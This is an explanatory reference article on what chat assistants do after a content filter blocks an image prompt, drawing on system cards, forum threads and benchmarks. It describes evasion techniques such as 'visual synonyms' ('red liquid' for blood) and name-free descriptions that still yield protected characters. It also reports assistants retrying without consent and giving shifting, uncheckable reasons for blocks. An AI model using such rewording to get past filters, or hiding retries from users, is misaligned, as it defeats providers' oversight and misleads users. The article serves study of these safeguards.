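# When a chat assistant rewords an image request that a content filter has blocked

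## How the assistant, the image generator and the filters are connected

When a user asks a chat assistant such as ChatGPT for a picture, two models are usually involved. The assistant, which is the chat model that talks with the user, writes a description called the image prompt and sends it to an image generator, a model that turns descriptions into images. The image prompt may differ a good deal from what the user typed. Companies that offer such services publish policies on what the pictures may not show, and they enforce those policies partly with filters, which are automatic checks that run separately from the assistant. Before an image is generated, a prompt filter checks the image prompt and any pictures the user has uploaded. An output filter checks the finished image before the user sees it. A block occurs when either filter stops a request or withholds a picture.

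An assistant that meets a block can reword the request and submit it again. This sometimes gets a harmless request through after the filter misread it, but it can also get a forbidden one past the filter. Even rare errors add up at the scale of these systems. *Introducing Images 2.6* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's image tools produce 4 billion pictures a week. At that volume, a filter that wrongly withheld one picture in a thousand would withhold about four million a week.

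### One request, from message to screen

Suppose a teacher asks an assistant for an illustration of a medieval battle for a school history book. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), the safety document for the image tool that ChatGPT gained in March of that year, generally allows violence in artistic, creative or fictional contexts and lists education and historical exploration among the uses the company wants to support. It restricts photorealistic, graphically violent images in certain contexts. A drawn battle for schoolchildren is well within the policy, but close enough to its limits that the request is relevant to each check.

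The assistant is the first part of the system to read the teacher's message, and it also has the earlier conversation. OpenAI describes the chat model as a first line of defense because its safety training can lead it to refuse to start the image process. OpenAI also applies extra safeguards to users it believes to be under 18, so a pupil who typed the teacher's exact words might get a stricter answer.

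If the assistant goes ahead, it writes the image prompt, which may run to a paragraph even though the teacher typed only a dozen words. When OpenAI attached its image generator DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT in 2023, it tuned the combination so that the chat model (then GPT-4) would add details to a vague request to make a more compelling picture, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). For a battle, the added details might include banners and a castle, but also wounded men and dead horses. The prompt filter receives these details even though the teacher mentioned none of them.

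In the 2025 design, that filter consists of classifiers, programs trained to sort text or pictures into categories such as allowed and forbidden. After the assistant calls the image tool, they check the prompt, including any uploaded pictures, and can stop the tool from generating anything. If the teacher had uploaded a class photograph and asked to see the pupils in armour, the words would still have been harmless, but another classifier would have sorted the photograph as showing no photorealistic person, a photorealistic adult or a photorealistic child. At launch, OpenAI did not allow edits to uploaded pictures of photorealistic children. It had also tuned the classifier to treat doubtful cases as children, so a photograph of a young-looking adult could stop the request too. If an uploaded picture matches known child sexual abuse material, OpenAI rejects it, reports it to the US clearinghouse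 for such material and bans the account.

The generator comes next. None of these documents describes the generator as deciding whether to proceed, but its training limits what it can draw. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI filtered the most explicit sexual and violent images out of the training data. A generator can also add things that nobody requested. In a trial of an early version of DALL·E 3, covering more than 100,000 requests, OpenAI found about 3,500 images of public figures, and the model occasionally drew such people when the user had not named them. A check on the user's words could not have caught those cases. OpenAI responded with several measures, including a filter on the finished images.

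Work on another output filter, for sexual imagery, gave OpenAI a more general reason to check the picture as well as the text. The developers first labelled the filter's training pictures by running the prompts through a text moderation tool, assuming that each picture would closely match its prompt. The labels were unreliable because prompts flagged as unsafe could still produce safe pictures. Testers also found that innocuous words could produce pictures OpenAI wanted to moderate, and OpenAI saw this as a weakness of input classifiers and a reason to use several layers of safeguards. Even an output filter may examine only part of the picture. OpenAI's classifier at first examined only the centre of each image, and it caught more when the developers had it examine three crops and keep the worst score.

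By 2025 the output filter combined classifiers for child sexual abuse material with what OpenAI calls a safety-focused reasoning monitor. OpenAI trained this model, which handles both text and images, to reason about the company's content policies. For the battle picture, such a monitor would have to assess how graphic the wounds are and how closely the drawing resembles a photograph. If it finds no violation, the picture appears on the teacher's screen.

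If a filter blocks a request, the response depends on the route. Developers can call the generator directly from their own software, without a chat assistant. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a developer who had requested six images received only an error message that the safety system had rejected the request. The same developer reported that other requests return fewer images than requested, with no error field to explain the missing ones. The software may therefore have to detect a block from the missing images alone.

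### Refusal and block

A refusal and a block may look the same to the teacher, since no picture arrives in either case. OpenAI's 2025 addendum distinguishes them by whether the assistant has already called the image tool. The assistant decides to refuse before making that call, while a block comes after it, from a check the assistant does not control.

The assistant and the filter base their decisions on different information. The assistant has the conversation, in which the teacher may have mentioned the school book, the age of the readers and the chapter on the Hundred Years' War. A filter that reads only the image prompt has none of these details unless the assistant included them, so it could block a battle scene that it would have allowed with the context. It could also allow a neutrally worded prompt even though the user revealed a bad purpose in the chat.

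Rewording raises a problem particularly after a block, when a specific check has rejected a specific prompt and the assistant can write another. After a refusal, there is no image prompt, and the assistant has acted on its own judgement of the request. The filters and the assistant's refusals are separate enough that OpenAI could score the filters alone and then with the refusals added. Adding the refusals made the system somewhat safer but also made it turn down more permitted requests.

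Companies do not use "refusal" and "block" consistently. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), "upstream refusals" are decisions that safety classifiers make before the request reaches the image model. Here they count as blocks, because a separate check makes them rather than the assistant. The DALL·E 3 card likewise uses "refusal" for cases where an input classifier finds a violation.

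### Three designs, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's 2023 card for DALL·E 3 lists five protections beyond changes to the generator: refusals by ChatGPT, classifiers that examine the messages between ChatGPT and its users, lists of blocked terms, classifiers for finished images, and "prompt transformations". In these transformations, ChatGPT rewrote the user's prompt without being asked to, partly to get better pictures and partly to bring the prompt within the guidelines. It removed the names of public figures, described branded objects in generic terms and gave specific attributes to people whom the user had left vague. When OpenAI tested requests for public figures, it accepted either a refusal or a modified prompt that no longer led to a picture of the person.

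OpenAI also noted that automatic rewriting may alter a prompt's meaning, carry its own biases or not suit the user. Early versions added too much detail, sometimes putting people into scenes that had none or giving human traits to things that were not human. The company tried using a second language model to rewrite ChatGPT's version of the prompt, and this more closely followed its guidelines on describing people. Because of trade-offs among speed, performance and user experience, it launched without the second model and relied on tuned instructions to ChatGPT, so this safeguard depended largely on how well ChatGPT followed them.

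By 2023, OpenAI had also built a retry into DALL·E 3. When the output classifier detected a sexually suggestive image, the system resubmitted the prompt with a special flag. DALL·E 3 was a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step, and the flag made the classifier steer those steps away from whatever had triggered it. OpenAI built this for innocent prompts that had accidentally produced suggestive pictures. The retry left the prompt's wording unchanged and gave the filter more influence over the result, whereas an assistant that rewords a prompt gives the filter a new text to check.

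In its 2025 system, OpenAI built 4o image generation into the same model that handles text and images in ChatGPT. The model produces a picture piece by piece, much as a language model produces a sentence. The safety design still separates the assistant from the generator. OpenAI describes a chat model that may or may not call an image tool, a check on the prompt after the call, and a check on the result. It no longer lists prompt transformation among its safeguards. OpenAI also stopped trying to prevent every picture of an adult public figure and allowed such people to opt out, which removed one of the main reasons for deleting names from prompts.

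ChatGPT Images 2.0, which followed in April 2026, runs more checks before generating an image. Classifiers first check the request and block it if they find a violation. If the request reaches the image system, a reasoning model checks all the text and pictures that the image tool receives, and later the finished image. The teacher's battle request would thus go through two checks before the image is generated and one after. OpenAI said it added new safeguards partly because the model's greater realism could otherwise allow more convincing fakes of real people and events.

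Images 2.0 also brought rewriting back in another form. In its thinking mode, the system can search the web and reason about a request before it draws. For the school book, it might look up the armour of the period. OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn adversarial requests, which are written to draw out forbidden pictures, into safe ones. In 2023, ChatGPT changed prompts under instructions about particular things, such as names and brands. Training gave the thinking model a broader tendency to replace what the user wanted with something permitted.

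OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes the same sequence, with changes to what some of the checks can consider. Large language models now carry out the first policy check. The system analyses uploaded pictures and prompts together to find malicious edits, a sensible addition because a photograph and a sentence that are harmless separately can be harmful together. OpenAI also says the reasoning model is trained to reason about "prompt intent" as well as content policies. Images 2.6 followed in November, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for it.

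The user's intent is harder to infer from an image prompt than the content is, because the assistant may have written the prompt, and its paraphrases tend to be fluent and neutral whatever the user had in mind. A monitor that infers intent from such a prompt is partly responding to the assistant's style. At least for biological weapons, OpenAI also uses automated systems and human reviewers to check conversations afterward, and it suspends some accounts that show a pattern of misuse. This review can find a purpose that the image prompt left out, though possibly only after the user has the picture.

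### Rewriting first, filtering second

Microsoft sold access to DALL·E 3 through its Azure cloud service, and its documentation, *Prompt transformation*, states the order of the steps. A language model first revised the customer's prompt to improve the picture and add safety guidance. Azure's content filter then evaluated the prompt and, where applicable, the image. If the filter blocked the request, the service reported the violation's category and severity. Customers could not turn off or adjust the revision. Microsoft retired the model in March 2026.

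In Microsoft's example, a customer's six-word prompt for a watercolour of the Seattle skyline became a revised prompt of more than 80 words, which added a setting sun, the Space Needle, Puget Sound and a snow-covered Mount Rainier. Revisions also varied from one run to the next, so the same prompt sent twice could produce two different texts. This matters little for a skyline, but for the teacher's medieval battle, one revision might focus on heraldry and another on the wounded, and a filter could pass the first and block the second.

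The order also affects what can be learned from a filter's record. According to Microsoft, the safety guidance in the revision was meant to reduce requests for disallowed content, including public figures, trademarked characters and violence. When the revision worked, it removed the forbidden element before the filter ran, so the filter had nothing to block. When the revision changed the words but the new prompt would still produce the same picture, the prompt check could also pass it, and the two cases could be distinguished only by checking the image. Azure at least returned the revised text to the customer, who could compare it with the original.

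In all of these designs, the assistant, or a language model doing the same job, is both a safeguard and the author of the text that the prompt filter judges. As a safeguard, it can refuse a request or remove what the policy forbids. If the filter rejects its text and it is free to write another version, that version could be a needed correction or a way around the filter.

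## What assistants do after a block

If a filter blocks the teacher's battle scene, the assistant can respond in four ways. These differ in who decides whether to try again and how much the teacher finds out.

The assistant can stop and report the block. The teacher then knows that a filter intervened and can decide whether to try again, and in what words. The assistant can instead propose a new wording and wait for consent. The teacher still decides whether to proceed, but the assistant has chosen the words. Unless the assistant shows the new prompt, a teacher who agrees to let it "adjust the description" doesn't know what will change.

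The assistant can also reword the prompt and resubmit it without asking. If it then tells the teacher about the block and the change, the teacher can still reject the result. If it says nothing, the teacher gets a picture that may be missing the wounded soldiers and cannot tell whether the assistant removed them to satisfy a filter or the generator happened to leave them out.

### Offers to reword

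Most of the published cases involve ChatGPT, which typically suggested a change and waited for the user to reply. In *Content policy issues with prompts*, a November 2023 thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user complained that ChatGPT offered to fix rejected prompts without being able to identify the problem, and that the replacements were also blocked. One rejected prompt, written by ChatGPT, described a former entertainer who had become a warlord in a wasteland. ChatGPT said the cause might be the description of the man or the post-apocalyptic theme. Participants in the thread concluded that it was the name of the Mad Max films, which ChatGPT had copied from the user's request into the prompt.

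On 15 September 2024, a writer for the Internet Governance Project, an internet policy group, asked an assistant for a picture of a world where robots keep humans as slaves. The assistant wrote a long prompt that added ragged clothes and chains, which the writer had not mentioned. It said it would generate the image, then reported that the request violated the content policy. That order suggests a block, although the published conversation does not include the error. The assistant offered a different type of scene and later suggested one of humans and robots collaborating. It never proposed keeping the subject without the chains, yet it readily wrote a short story about the enslaved humans.

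The longest exchanges are in *Can not generate Quilts, or textile images in ChatGPT*, a forum thread from about spring 2025. One user wanted Art Nouveau flowers for a colouring book. ChatGPT attributed the first block to the phrase "adult coloring books", then attributed later ones to any mention of colouring books and to the word "outlined" in combination with others. Each time, it proposed a version without those words and asked whether to proceed. By the third block, it was proposing to "bypass this entirely", as if the filter were something to get around rather than a judgement about the picture. The tulip image failed five times, and the daffodil image that followed failed once.

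The user asked to see the original prompt, which contained the name of Alphonse Mucha, an artist the user had not mentioned. ChatGPT listed three other possible causes of the block, but not the name. Another forum member pointed to it, and a version of the prompt without it produced a picture. This suggests that the name caused the first block, but nobody established whether it was still in the later prompts that failed.

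A similar exchange appears in the thread *OpenAI's Image Generation Is Becoming Useless*. A user asked in Spanish for a big-eyed kitten in the style of the comics artist Frank Miller, and ChatGPT reported a policy violation. When the user asked for an English translation of the prompt, ChatGPT replaced Miller's name with a description of high-contrast noir comics and didn't mention the change. The user agreed to try this version. It failed, and ChatGPT proposed a more playful cartoon kitten. The discussion dates from August 2025 or later, since a post on the thread's first page mentions ChatGPT 5.

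Some users wanted ChatGPT to consult them less before rewording a blocked prompt. In the thread *DALL-E Solution for "The image cannot be generated"*, apparently from 2024, one user asked why ChatGPT kept reporting violations when it could have replaced the troublesome words itself. A user there also complained that a failed request counted against the image allowance. Another member advised ordering ChatGPT to fix the prompt and try again.

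In *Synthetic imaginaries of “sensitive” AI* (2025), Pilipets and Geboers started with 50 images on war, protest, pornography, art and memes. They had GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, write a five-sentence story about each image and turn the story into a new picture. Policy restrictions blocked many of the new pictures, so the researchers asked GPT-4o to revise those stories to comply with the platform's policies, sometimes over several rounds. They knew about the restrictions and chose to continue, but they left most of the rewriting to the model because they wanted to see what it would change.

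### Consent to a text someone else wrote

Users who approve an assistant's changes to a blocked request can feel responsible for the assistant's choices. A user in the undated forum thread *Worried about being banned* described talking with ChatGPT in Japanese and asking for pictures such as a dance at a ball or two boys hugging. When a request was rejected, ChatGPT would say so, suggest changes and ask for approval. The user approved the changes, and most of the revised requests succeeded. After reading forum posts about circumvention, the user began to fear a penalty for having approved them.

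The fear had some basis. OpenAI's *Why was my ChatGPT prompt blocked?* lists apparent attempts to circumvent content policies among the reasons for blocking a prompt, and several reworded attempts could look like that, whoever wrote them. But the post describes a worry, not an actual penalty. The user also admitted to deliberately getting around one block, so the assistant's suggestions were not the only cause for concern.

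The system may still block an alternative that the assistant offers. In *The Violation State*, DeVilling (2026) tested this more systematically than the forum users could. In preliminary trials, DeVilling uploaded a watermarked photograph from a property listing and asked ChatGPT to remove the text. ChatGPT declined and sometimes offered to generate a clean recreation of the room. When DeVilling accepted, ChatGPT refused to generate it.

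In the main test, on 14 November 2025, DeVilling opened 30 conversations with those two requests, then asked in each for four harmless pictures: a kitchen, a bedroom, an abstract pattern and a coffee cup. ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.1, refused 116 of the 120 requests. In ten conversations without the photograph, it fulfilled all 40. The requests were worded identically in both groups, so their wording cannot explain the difference, and rewording the coffee cup request would not have addressed the cause. A user in another forum thread, *TO OPENAI*, also reported informally that a prompt that failed in one chat worked when pasted into a new one.

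DeVilling calls all 116 outcomes refusals, but the displayed replies do not show whether the assistant or a separate filter was responsible. The test also covered only one product on one day. Even so, the difference between the two groups is too large to attribute to chance. DeVilling also claims that the effect did not fade within ten minutes. The evidence for this is weaker, because the first 20 conversations lacked systematic timing data and the timed results add up to 117 refusals instead of 116.

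### Retries without consent

The clearest case of automatic rewording comes from a developer's own program, described in *Weird safety system catch when generating image*, an undated forum thread from the GPT-3 period. The developer was making a game in which GPT described what the player saw and an image model illustrated it. After the image model rejected a description of a hall full of clockwork machines, the developer wrote a loop that caught the error, asked GPT to rephrase the description and submitted the result. This usually worked after a few tries, but it required extra calls to the models.

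The developer decided in advance that GPT would reword any blocked request, and GPT chose the new wording each time. Players would not know about the block or the rewording unless the game displayed them. The developer was still asking the forum what the filter had caught. One person replied that the problem was the length of the text, not its content, but another disputed the length limit that this explanation assumed.

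Companies that resell access to a model can add their own retries. APIYI, which resells OpenAI's image models, used to retry a request once internally after a safety rejection, according to its notice *gpt-image-2-all / vip Now Surfaces Safety 500 Directly · Internal Retry Removed* (2026). Some customers then saw error 429, the standard web code for too many requests, when OpenAI's safety system had rejected the request. APIYI removed the retry on 13 May 2026 and began passing on the original error. The notice does not mention any rewording. A hidden retry can still mislead customers, because those who believe the service is busy will wait and send the same request again.

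It is harder to establish whether ChatGPT has instructions to retry. *Exploring the DALLE Tool Guidelines Provided by ChatGPT* (2024) reproduces an unofficial copy of its image instructions from July of that year. They forbid asking permission before generating a picture and prescribe substitutions for recent artists' names and copyrighted characters. These rules apply to the first prompt, and the instructions don't cover what to do after a block.

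DEJAN's *GPT-5 System Prompt* reproduces a later unofficial copy, dated 7 August 2025, whose instructions could support either stopping or retrying. Under them, ChatGPT must refuse requests that violate the content policy "without offering suggestions". It must also avoid closing questions such as "would you like me to" and take the next step when it is obvious. An assistant that treated a block as proof of a violation would stop, but one that considered the block a mistake might see rewording the prompt as the obvious next step. In the kitten exchange, ChatGPT instead made suggestions and then asked permission. The copy may be inaccurate, the instructions may have been different on the day of the exchange, or ChatGPT may not have followed them.

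### What a block message tells the assistant

An assistant needs to know what was wrong with a prompt to correct it intelligently. The error messages that developers receive give some idea of what an assistant might be told, although a company may send its own assistant different information.

Google Cloud documents some of the more informative messages. Google's model usually refuses in ordinary text, but when a filter intervenes, the developer may receive a code that identifies a category, such as violence or celebrities, and in most cases whether the problem was in the prompt or the finished image. If the battle scene returned the code for violence in the image, the assistant could ask for less gore, but the code would not identify which wound or weapon had caused the block.

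OpenAI's messages can be similarly specific. The error in *API Issue* listed the stage as "output" and the category as "sexual". It did not identify which of the six requested pictures, or what in them, had led to the block.

Other messages are much less useful. In *Does no one care about these absurd content restriction policies?*, CodeKidz (2024) posted a message showing that Microsoft's Azure service had rated a prompt for a basic stick figure as safe in the categories of hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, but blocked it anyway. A 2026 answer in *Request for assistance errors with images edits* quotes an Azure message whose only explanation is a failure "as a result of our safety system". In *Persistent 'Other Block Reason' error on Nano Banana Pro* (2026), a Google AI Studio user reports getting the reason "other" whenever a request included reference images. The chat then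 locked, so the user had to start a new conversation to try again.

When the block message gives no reason, the assistant must guess, and it may present its guess to the user as fact. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new AI image capabilities are genuinely amazing, but they’re so frustrating* describes a journalist's attempts to put a few lines of poetry on a gravestone, a stone tablet, a signpost and a coffee mug, all of which ChatGPT turned down. For the mug, it cited a rule against realistic, readable text on physical objects. When the journalist asked for the words without an object, it cited a rule against lengthy text. ChatGPT may have refused these requests itself, without a filter blocking them, but either way its explanation changed with each request and the journalist could not check it.

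Some guesses are better. In 13 of DeVilling's 30 conversations, ChatGPT attributed the failures to the earlier requests, which fits the experiment's results. Four times it suggested starting a new conversation. Yet in one conversation, after refusing to make the abstract pattern, it advised the user to ask for a completely original abstract pattern, which was more or less the request it had just refused.

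*Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes a rewriter that has much more information than a chat assistant has after a block. To build its training data, the developers gave a model both the prompt and the resulting image. The model had to judge whether the image was safe, briefly explain its decision, and either keep the prompt or change it while preserving as much of the original intent as possible. An assistant whose prompt fails at the prompt filter has no image to examine. If the filter accepts a later version after the assistant changes several words at once, the assistant can't determine which change mattered or whether the new picture differs in the respect that triggered the block.

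### Why the assistant may try again

Training to complete tasks probably makes assistants more likely to try again after a block, though this is an inference that these cases don't demonstrate. Developers reward assistants for answers that people find helpful and, when the assistants use tools, for finishing the job. In most such jobs, an error means the assistant needs to fix something, such as a misspelled file name or a missing required field, and send the call again. An assistant that has learned this habit may respond to a block the same way.

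The wording of the error may make a block look like a malformed request. The Azure error that CodeKidz posted has the type "invalid_request_error", which could equally describe a missing field. OpenAI's error in *API Issue* has the type "image_generation_user_error", and a separate code shows that moderation was the cause. An assistant has to recognise from such details that the block is a policy decision and that sending a corrected call may be the wrong response.

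Safety training teaches assistants to refuse forbidden requests, so it should discourage them from rewording blocked ones. But an assistant that has called the image tool has usually already judged the request acceptable, so it has reason to think the filter made a mistake. ChatGPT's replies about the tulips fit this explanation, since it repeatedly assured the user that the request was harmless and proposed another version. They also fit a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT was agreeing with an annoyed customer.

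### How often assistants retry

No company or researcher appears to have published figures on how often assistants reword and resubmit a blocked prompt without being asked. The forum threads show that ChatGPT sometimes offered to reword between 2023 and 2025, but they are not a basis for estimating a rate. People post when something fails, the requests they are willing to show in public are mostly harmless, and someone who got a forbidden picture through has little reason to report it.

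Silent retries are especially hard to find in this kind of evidence because a successful one looks like an ordinary success. Even when a reply reports a block, the assistant may have made an earlier attempt that the user never saw. DeVilling saved the text displayed in each conversation, which would not reveal a hidden second call to the image tool. The complaint that ChatGPT would not replace troublesome words by itself is some evidence against routine silent rewording in 2024, but only for the cases that user noticed.

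For its September 2026 system card, OpenAI ran prompts designed to produce forbidden images and sorted the results into safe images, blocked images, and unsafe images that would have reached the user. With one of the two Images 2.5 models, 21.9% of the prompts ended in a block. The tests stopped there, and the card gives no figures for what an assistant does next or what happens when the prompt is reworded.

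The evidence from 2026 is mainly error messages and the reseller's notice. It includes no transcripts of assistants responding to a block, so it does not show that current products retry silently. The companies that run these products could check their records for how often a second call to the image tool follows a block with no user message in between.

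## Four kinds of rewriting: repair, needless change, softening and evasion

Ordinary descriptions of rewriting blur the difference between correcting a filter's mistake and getting around the filter. When ChatGPT began rewriting requests for DALL·E 3 in 2023, The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* called the rewriting a stealth form of moderation and also a way to bypass violations that seem unintentional. A bypass lets through the forbidden pictures that moderation should stop.

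Rewrites fall into four kinds, depending on whether the provider's policy permitted the picture the user asked for and whether the rewrite changed what the picture would show. The labels are this reference's own, since companies and researchers have no common terms for them.

| | The rewrite keeps what the picture would show | The rewrite changes what the picture would show |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted request | Repair | Needless change |
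| Forbidden request | Evasion | Softening, if the new picture is permitted |

Suppose a filter blocks the teacher's battle scene because the prompt asks for a "wide shot" and the filter associates "shot" with guns. If the assistant writes "wide view" instead, it repairs the prompt. If it removes the wounded soldiers, which the policy allows, it makes a needless change. Another user might ask for a photorealistic close-up of mutilated soldiers in a context where the policy forbids it. If the assistant changes this to a painting of an empty battlefield, it softens the request. If it describes the same close-up in different words, it evades the filter.

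A rewrite can also replace one forbidden picture with another, for example by moving the mutilated soldiers from a field to a street. This still counts as evasion, because a change to a forbidden request matters only if it makes the picture permitted.

### The definitions in symbols

Let x be the prompt that the filter blocked and x′ the assistant's new version. Let c(x) be what prompt x would depict, V the set of depictions that the policy forbids, and F(x) the filter's verdict, either block or accept. Every case therefore begins with F(x) = block. The signs ∈ and ∉ mean "belongs to" and "does not belong to", and ≈ means that two depictions agree in everything the user asked for.

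- Repair: c(x) ∉ V, c(x′) ∉ V, and c(x′) ≈ c(x).
- Needless change: c(x) ∉ V and c(x′) ∉ V, but not c(x′) ≈ c(x).
- Softening: c(x) ∈ V and c(x′) ∉ V.
- Evasion: c(x) ∈ V, c(x′) ∈ V, and F(x′) = accept.

Of the four kinds, only evasion depends on whether the filter allows the reworded request, x′. If the filter blocks x′, an attempt at evasion has failed. A repair still counts as one even if the filter wrongly blocks x′ too.

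The list omits one combination, in which a permitted request becomes a forbidden picture. For example, an assistant could add gore while rewording a request for a harmless battle scene. That would be a new violation, not a way of getting the original request through.

The sign ≈ compares the pictures with the user's request rather than with the blocked prompt, because the prompt may contain things the user never wanted. In the forum thread about colouring books, ChatGPT had added Alphonse Mucha's name to the prompt. Deleting the name was a repair because the version without it was at least as close to what the user had asked for. If the user had asked for Mucha's style, the same deletion might have been a needless change.

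Deciding whether two depictions agree takes judgement, because a small edit to a description can change more of the image than expected. In an example from OpenAI's DALL·E 3 card, adding the word "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park changed both the man's ethnicity and the blurred park behind him. The different park might not matter to a user who wanted a portrait, but it would matter to someone illustrating a story set in Paris.

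The generator can draw different pictures from the same prompt, so c(x) is strictly a range of possible pictures, some more likely than others. A rewrite may make a forbidden picture less likely without ruling it out. The same new prompt can then soften the request on one run and evade the filter on another.

### What acceptance can show

If filters never made mistakes, we could identify the kind of rewriting from their verdicts alone. A block would mean that c(x) ∈ V and a later acceptance would mean that c(x′) ∉ V, so every successful retry would be softening. Repair and needless change are possible only because filters sometimes block permitted requests, and evasion is possible only because they sometimes accept forbidden ones.

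Real filters make both kinds of mistake. For its ChatGPT Images 2.0 card, OpenAI had an automated grader judge each finished picture ten times and take the consensus, separately from the prompt and image checks. In the standard mode, the grader found 685 violating images, and the prompt check would have accepted the requests behind 156 of them. Those requests were first attempts to get forbidden pictures, not retries, but they show that an accepted prompt can still produce a forbidden picture.

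Some verdicts are misleading even as a rough guide. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) pairs harmless prompts that image systems tend to refuse with similar harmful ones. In the category of illegal activities, ChatGPT with DALL·E 3 refused 74% of the harmless prompts and 67% of the harmful ones. In one pair about drug smuggling, the version refused was the harmless one, which was set in a video game.

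Cheng and colleagues also had a language model rewrite harmless prompts to make refusals less likely. For illegal activities, ChatGPT's refusal rate fell from 74% to 3%, but human reviewers found that only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning. If the samples behind the two figures were alike, more than half of the accepted prompts had lost some of their meaning, so the acceptance rate overstates how many were repaired. For sexual content, 66.2% kept their meaning. The reviewers compared prompts rather than pictures, so these figures only approximate how often the depiction changed.

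Adding a safe context, such as an educational purpose, while keeping the sensitive words usually preserved the meaning of a request, whereas replacing those words with neutral ones often distorted it. So when a request is permitted, adding context is more likely to repair it, and replacing words is more likely to change it needlessly. When a request is forbidden, adding context can be a form of evasion. For example, an assistant that adds "for a medical textbook" to a request for forbidden pornography may get the same picture accepted.

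A record that the filter blocked one prompt and then accepted a reworded one fits all four kinds of rewriting. To tell them apart, someone has to judge the original request against the policy and then judge what the new prompt produces.

### Less blood and red liquid

If a filter blocks the teacher's battle scene and the assistant asks for less blood, the change could be any of the four kinds. It is needless if the teacher wanted some blood and the policy allows it in a drawing. It is a repair if the assistant had added the blood itself. If the scene was photorealistic and so graphic that the policy forbids it, asking for less blood is softening if it brings the picture within the rules. It is evasion if the filter accepts the new prompt but the picture is just as forbidden as before.

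Only the policy's limit separates the last two outcomes, and that limit may be hard to determine. In its 2025 addendum, OpenAI acknowledged that it is difficult to distinguish harmful graphic violence from violence shown for creative, educational or documentary purposes. An assistant may be confident that it has reduced the gore without knowing whether it has reduced it enough to comply with the policy.

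Replacing "blood" with "red liquid" looks more suspicious. OpenAI calls such innocuous wording a "visual synonym". The assistant has changed the words, but the generator may still draw the same picture. If that picture is forbidden, the rewording is clearly evasion.

The same substitution in the teacher's permitted drawing is a repair, provided the generator still draws blood. If the generator draws spilled wine instead, the substitution is a needless change. "Visual synonym" therefore names a technique that can fall into several cells of the table. A rule against every such substitution would prevent some evasion, but also some legitimate repairs.

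Researchers sometimes define these expressions more narrowly. Cheng and colleagues exclude prompts that someone has crafted to look safe but produce harmful pictures from their benchmark, and they attribute such prompts to human misuse. After a block, however, the person may have typed "blood" openly, and the assistant may have chosen "red liquid" as a milder phrase. The forbidden picture can then appear even though no one tried to deceive the filter.

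### Names and brands

In three of OpenAI's 2023 examples, the rewritten prompt replaced a person's name with a description and kept the rest of the scene. Kim Jong-un became "a political leader" on a Hawaiian beach with a ukulele, LeBron James became a professional basketball player riding in the Kentucky Derby, and Nelson Mandela became a well-respected elderly politician in a Black Panther suit.

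Removing the name softens the request if the new picture shows an unknown politician. But OpenAI used these examples to show that an early version of DALL·E 3 could still draw public figures whom the prompt did not name. If the picture still resembles the real politician, the rewrite has removed the name that a name filter looks for but kept the forbidden likeness.

OpenAI tested the launch version on 500 prompts from its trial that were especially likely to produce public figures. About 0.7% of them, or three or four prompts, produced a picture of a public figure. ChatGPT refused 33.8%, the image-generation side blocked or refused 29.0%, and the rest produced pictures without public figures. The low rate reflects all the safeguards together, including a filter that examined the finished image, so it does not show how well removing names works by itself. These rewrites also came before any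 block. An assistant that made the same edit after a block, in a system without a good output filter, might let through a larger share.

Invented characters allow a cleaner measurement. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) scores pictures of characters such as Mario and Batman in two ways. One score counts how many of 50 protected characters a detector recognises. The other measures whether the picture still has the general traits the user wanted, such as being a cartoon mouse. These scores roughly match the two questions in the table: whether the forbidden element is present and whether the picture still gives the user what they asked for.

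The image model Playground v2.5 produced about 30 recognisable characters when the prompts named them. He and colleagues then had GPT-4 rewrite the prompts using DALL·E's instructions to replace protected names with generic descriptions, and the number fell to about 14. The score for general traits rose slightly, from 0.75 to 0.80, probably because the rewritten prompts were more detailed. So rewriting often removed the character while keeping something the user might accept, but many characters were still recognisable. The detector was right about 82.5% of the time, so the exact counts are less reliable than the large drop.

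One rewritten prompt, for example, left out the name Mario but described a man from the world of classic video games with a bushy moustache, blue overalls and a red cap. A reader would recognise him at once, and the generator would still draw him. Across the tests, rewrites that failed to remove a character contained more of the words that commonly appear beside the character's name than rewrites that succeeded.

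Playground had no filter in this experiment, so the 14 surviving characters were failures of softening, not evasion. In contrast, He and colleagues found that DALL·E 3 blocked requests that named certain characters but produced them from some descriptions that omitted the names. This is closer to the full definition of evasion. If the policy forbids the character, replacing the blocked name with an accepted description is evasion, even if the writer only wanted to be helpful.

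Brands raise the same problem. OpenAI warned that some common objects are so strongly associated with a brand that the generator may draw the brand even when the prompt doesn't name it. If the policy forbids the logo, a generic description softens the request only if the logo is absent from the image. If the policy permits the logo, as it might in a parody, replacing the brand is a needless change and may spoil the joke.

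Removing the forbidden part of a request can also leave the user's purpose intact. Microsoft's *What is prompt transformation?* describes rewriting as a way to improve pictures "while maintaining intent". A softened request can work for an author who asks for Mario but would be happy with any cheerful plumber. It won't satisfy someone who wants Mario in particular, and an assistant that tries hard to preserve that user's intent is likely to describe Mario.

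### When the policy changes

Removing a public figure's name can go from softening to needless change when the policy changes, even if the prompt stays the same. After OpenAI relaxed its rule on adult public figures in 2025, an assistant that still replaced the politician in a permitted cartoon with an anonymous official would have been making a change the policy no longer required.

Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, explained the reasons in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). The company wanted to replace blanket refusals in sensitive areas with a more precise focus on preventing real-world harm. It let people opt out of being depicted because it did not want to decide who was important enough to need protection. It also stopped banning hate symbols outright, because they can appear in educational or cultural settings.

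V therefore depends on the date, the provider and sometimes the user, so the four labels apply only once someone has specified whose policy is in force. The same rewrite may be a repair for an adult but an evasion for a teenager, who is subject to stricter rules. Cheng and colleagues say that no universal definition separates harmful from benign prompts, and they show how a provider could adapt their benchmark to a stricter rule, such as allowing only works by dead authors.

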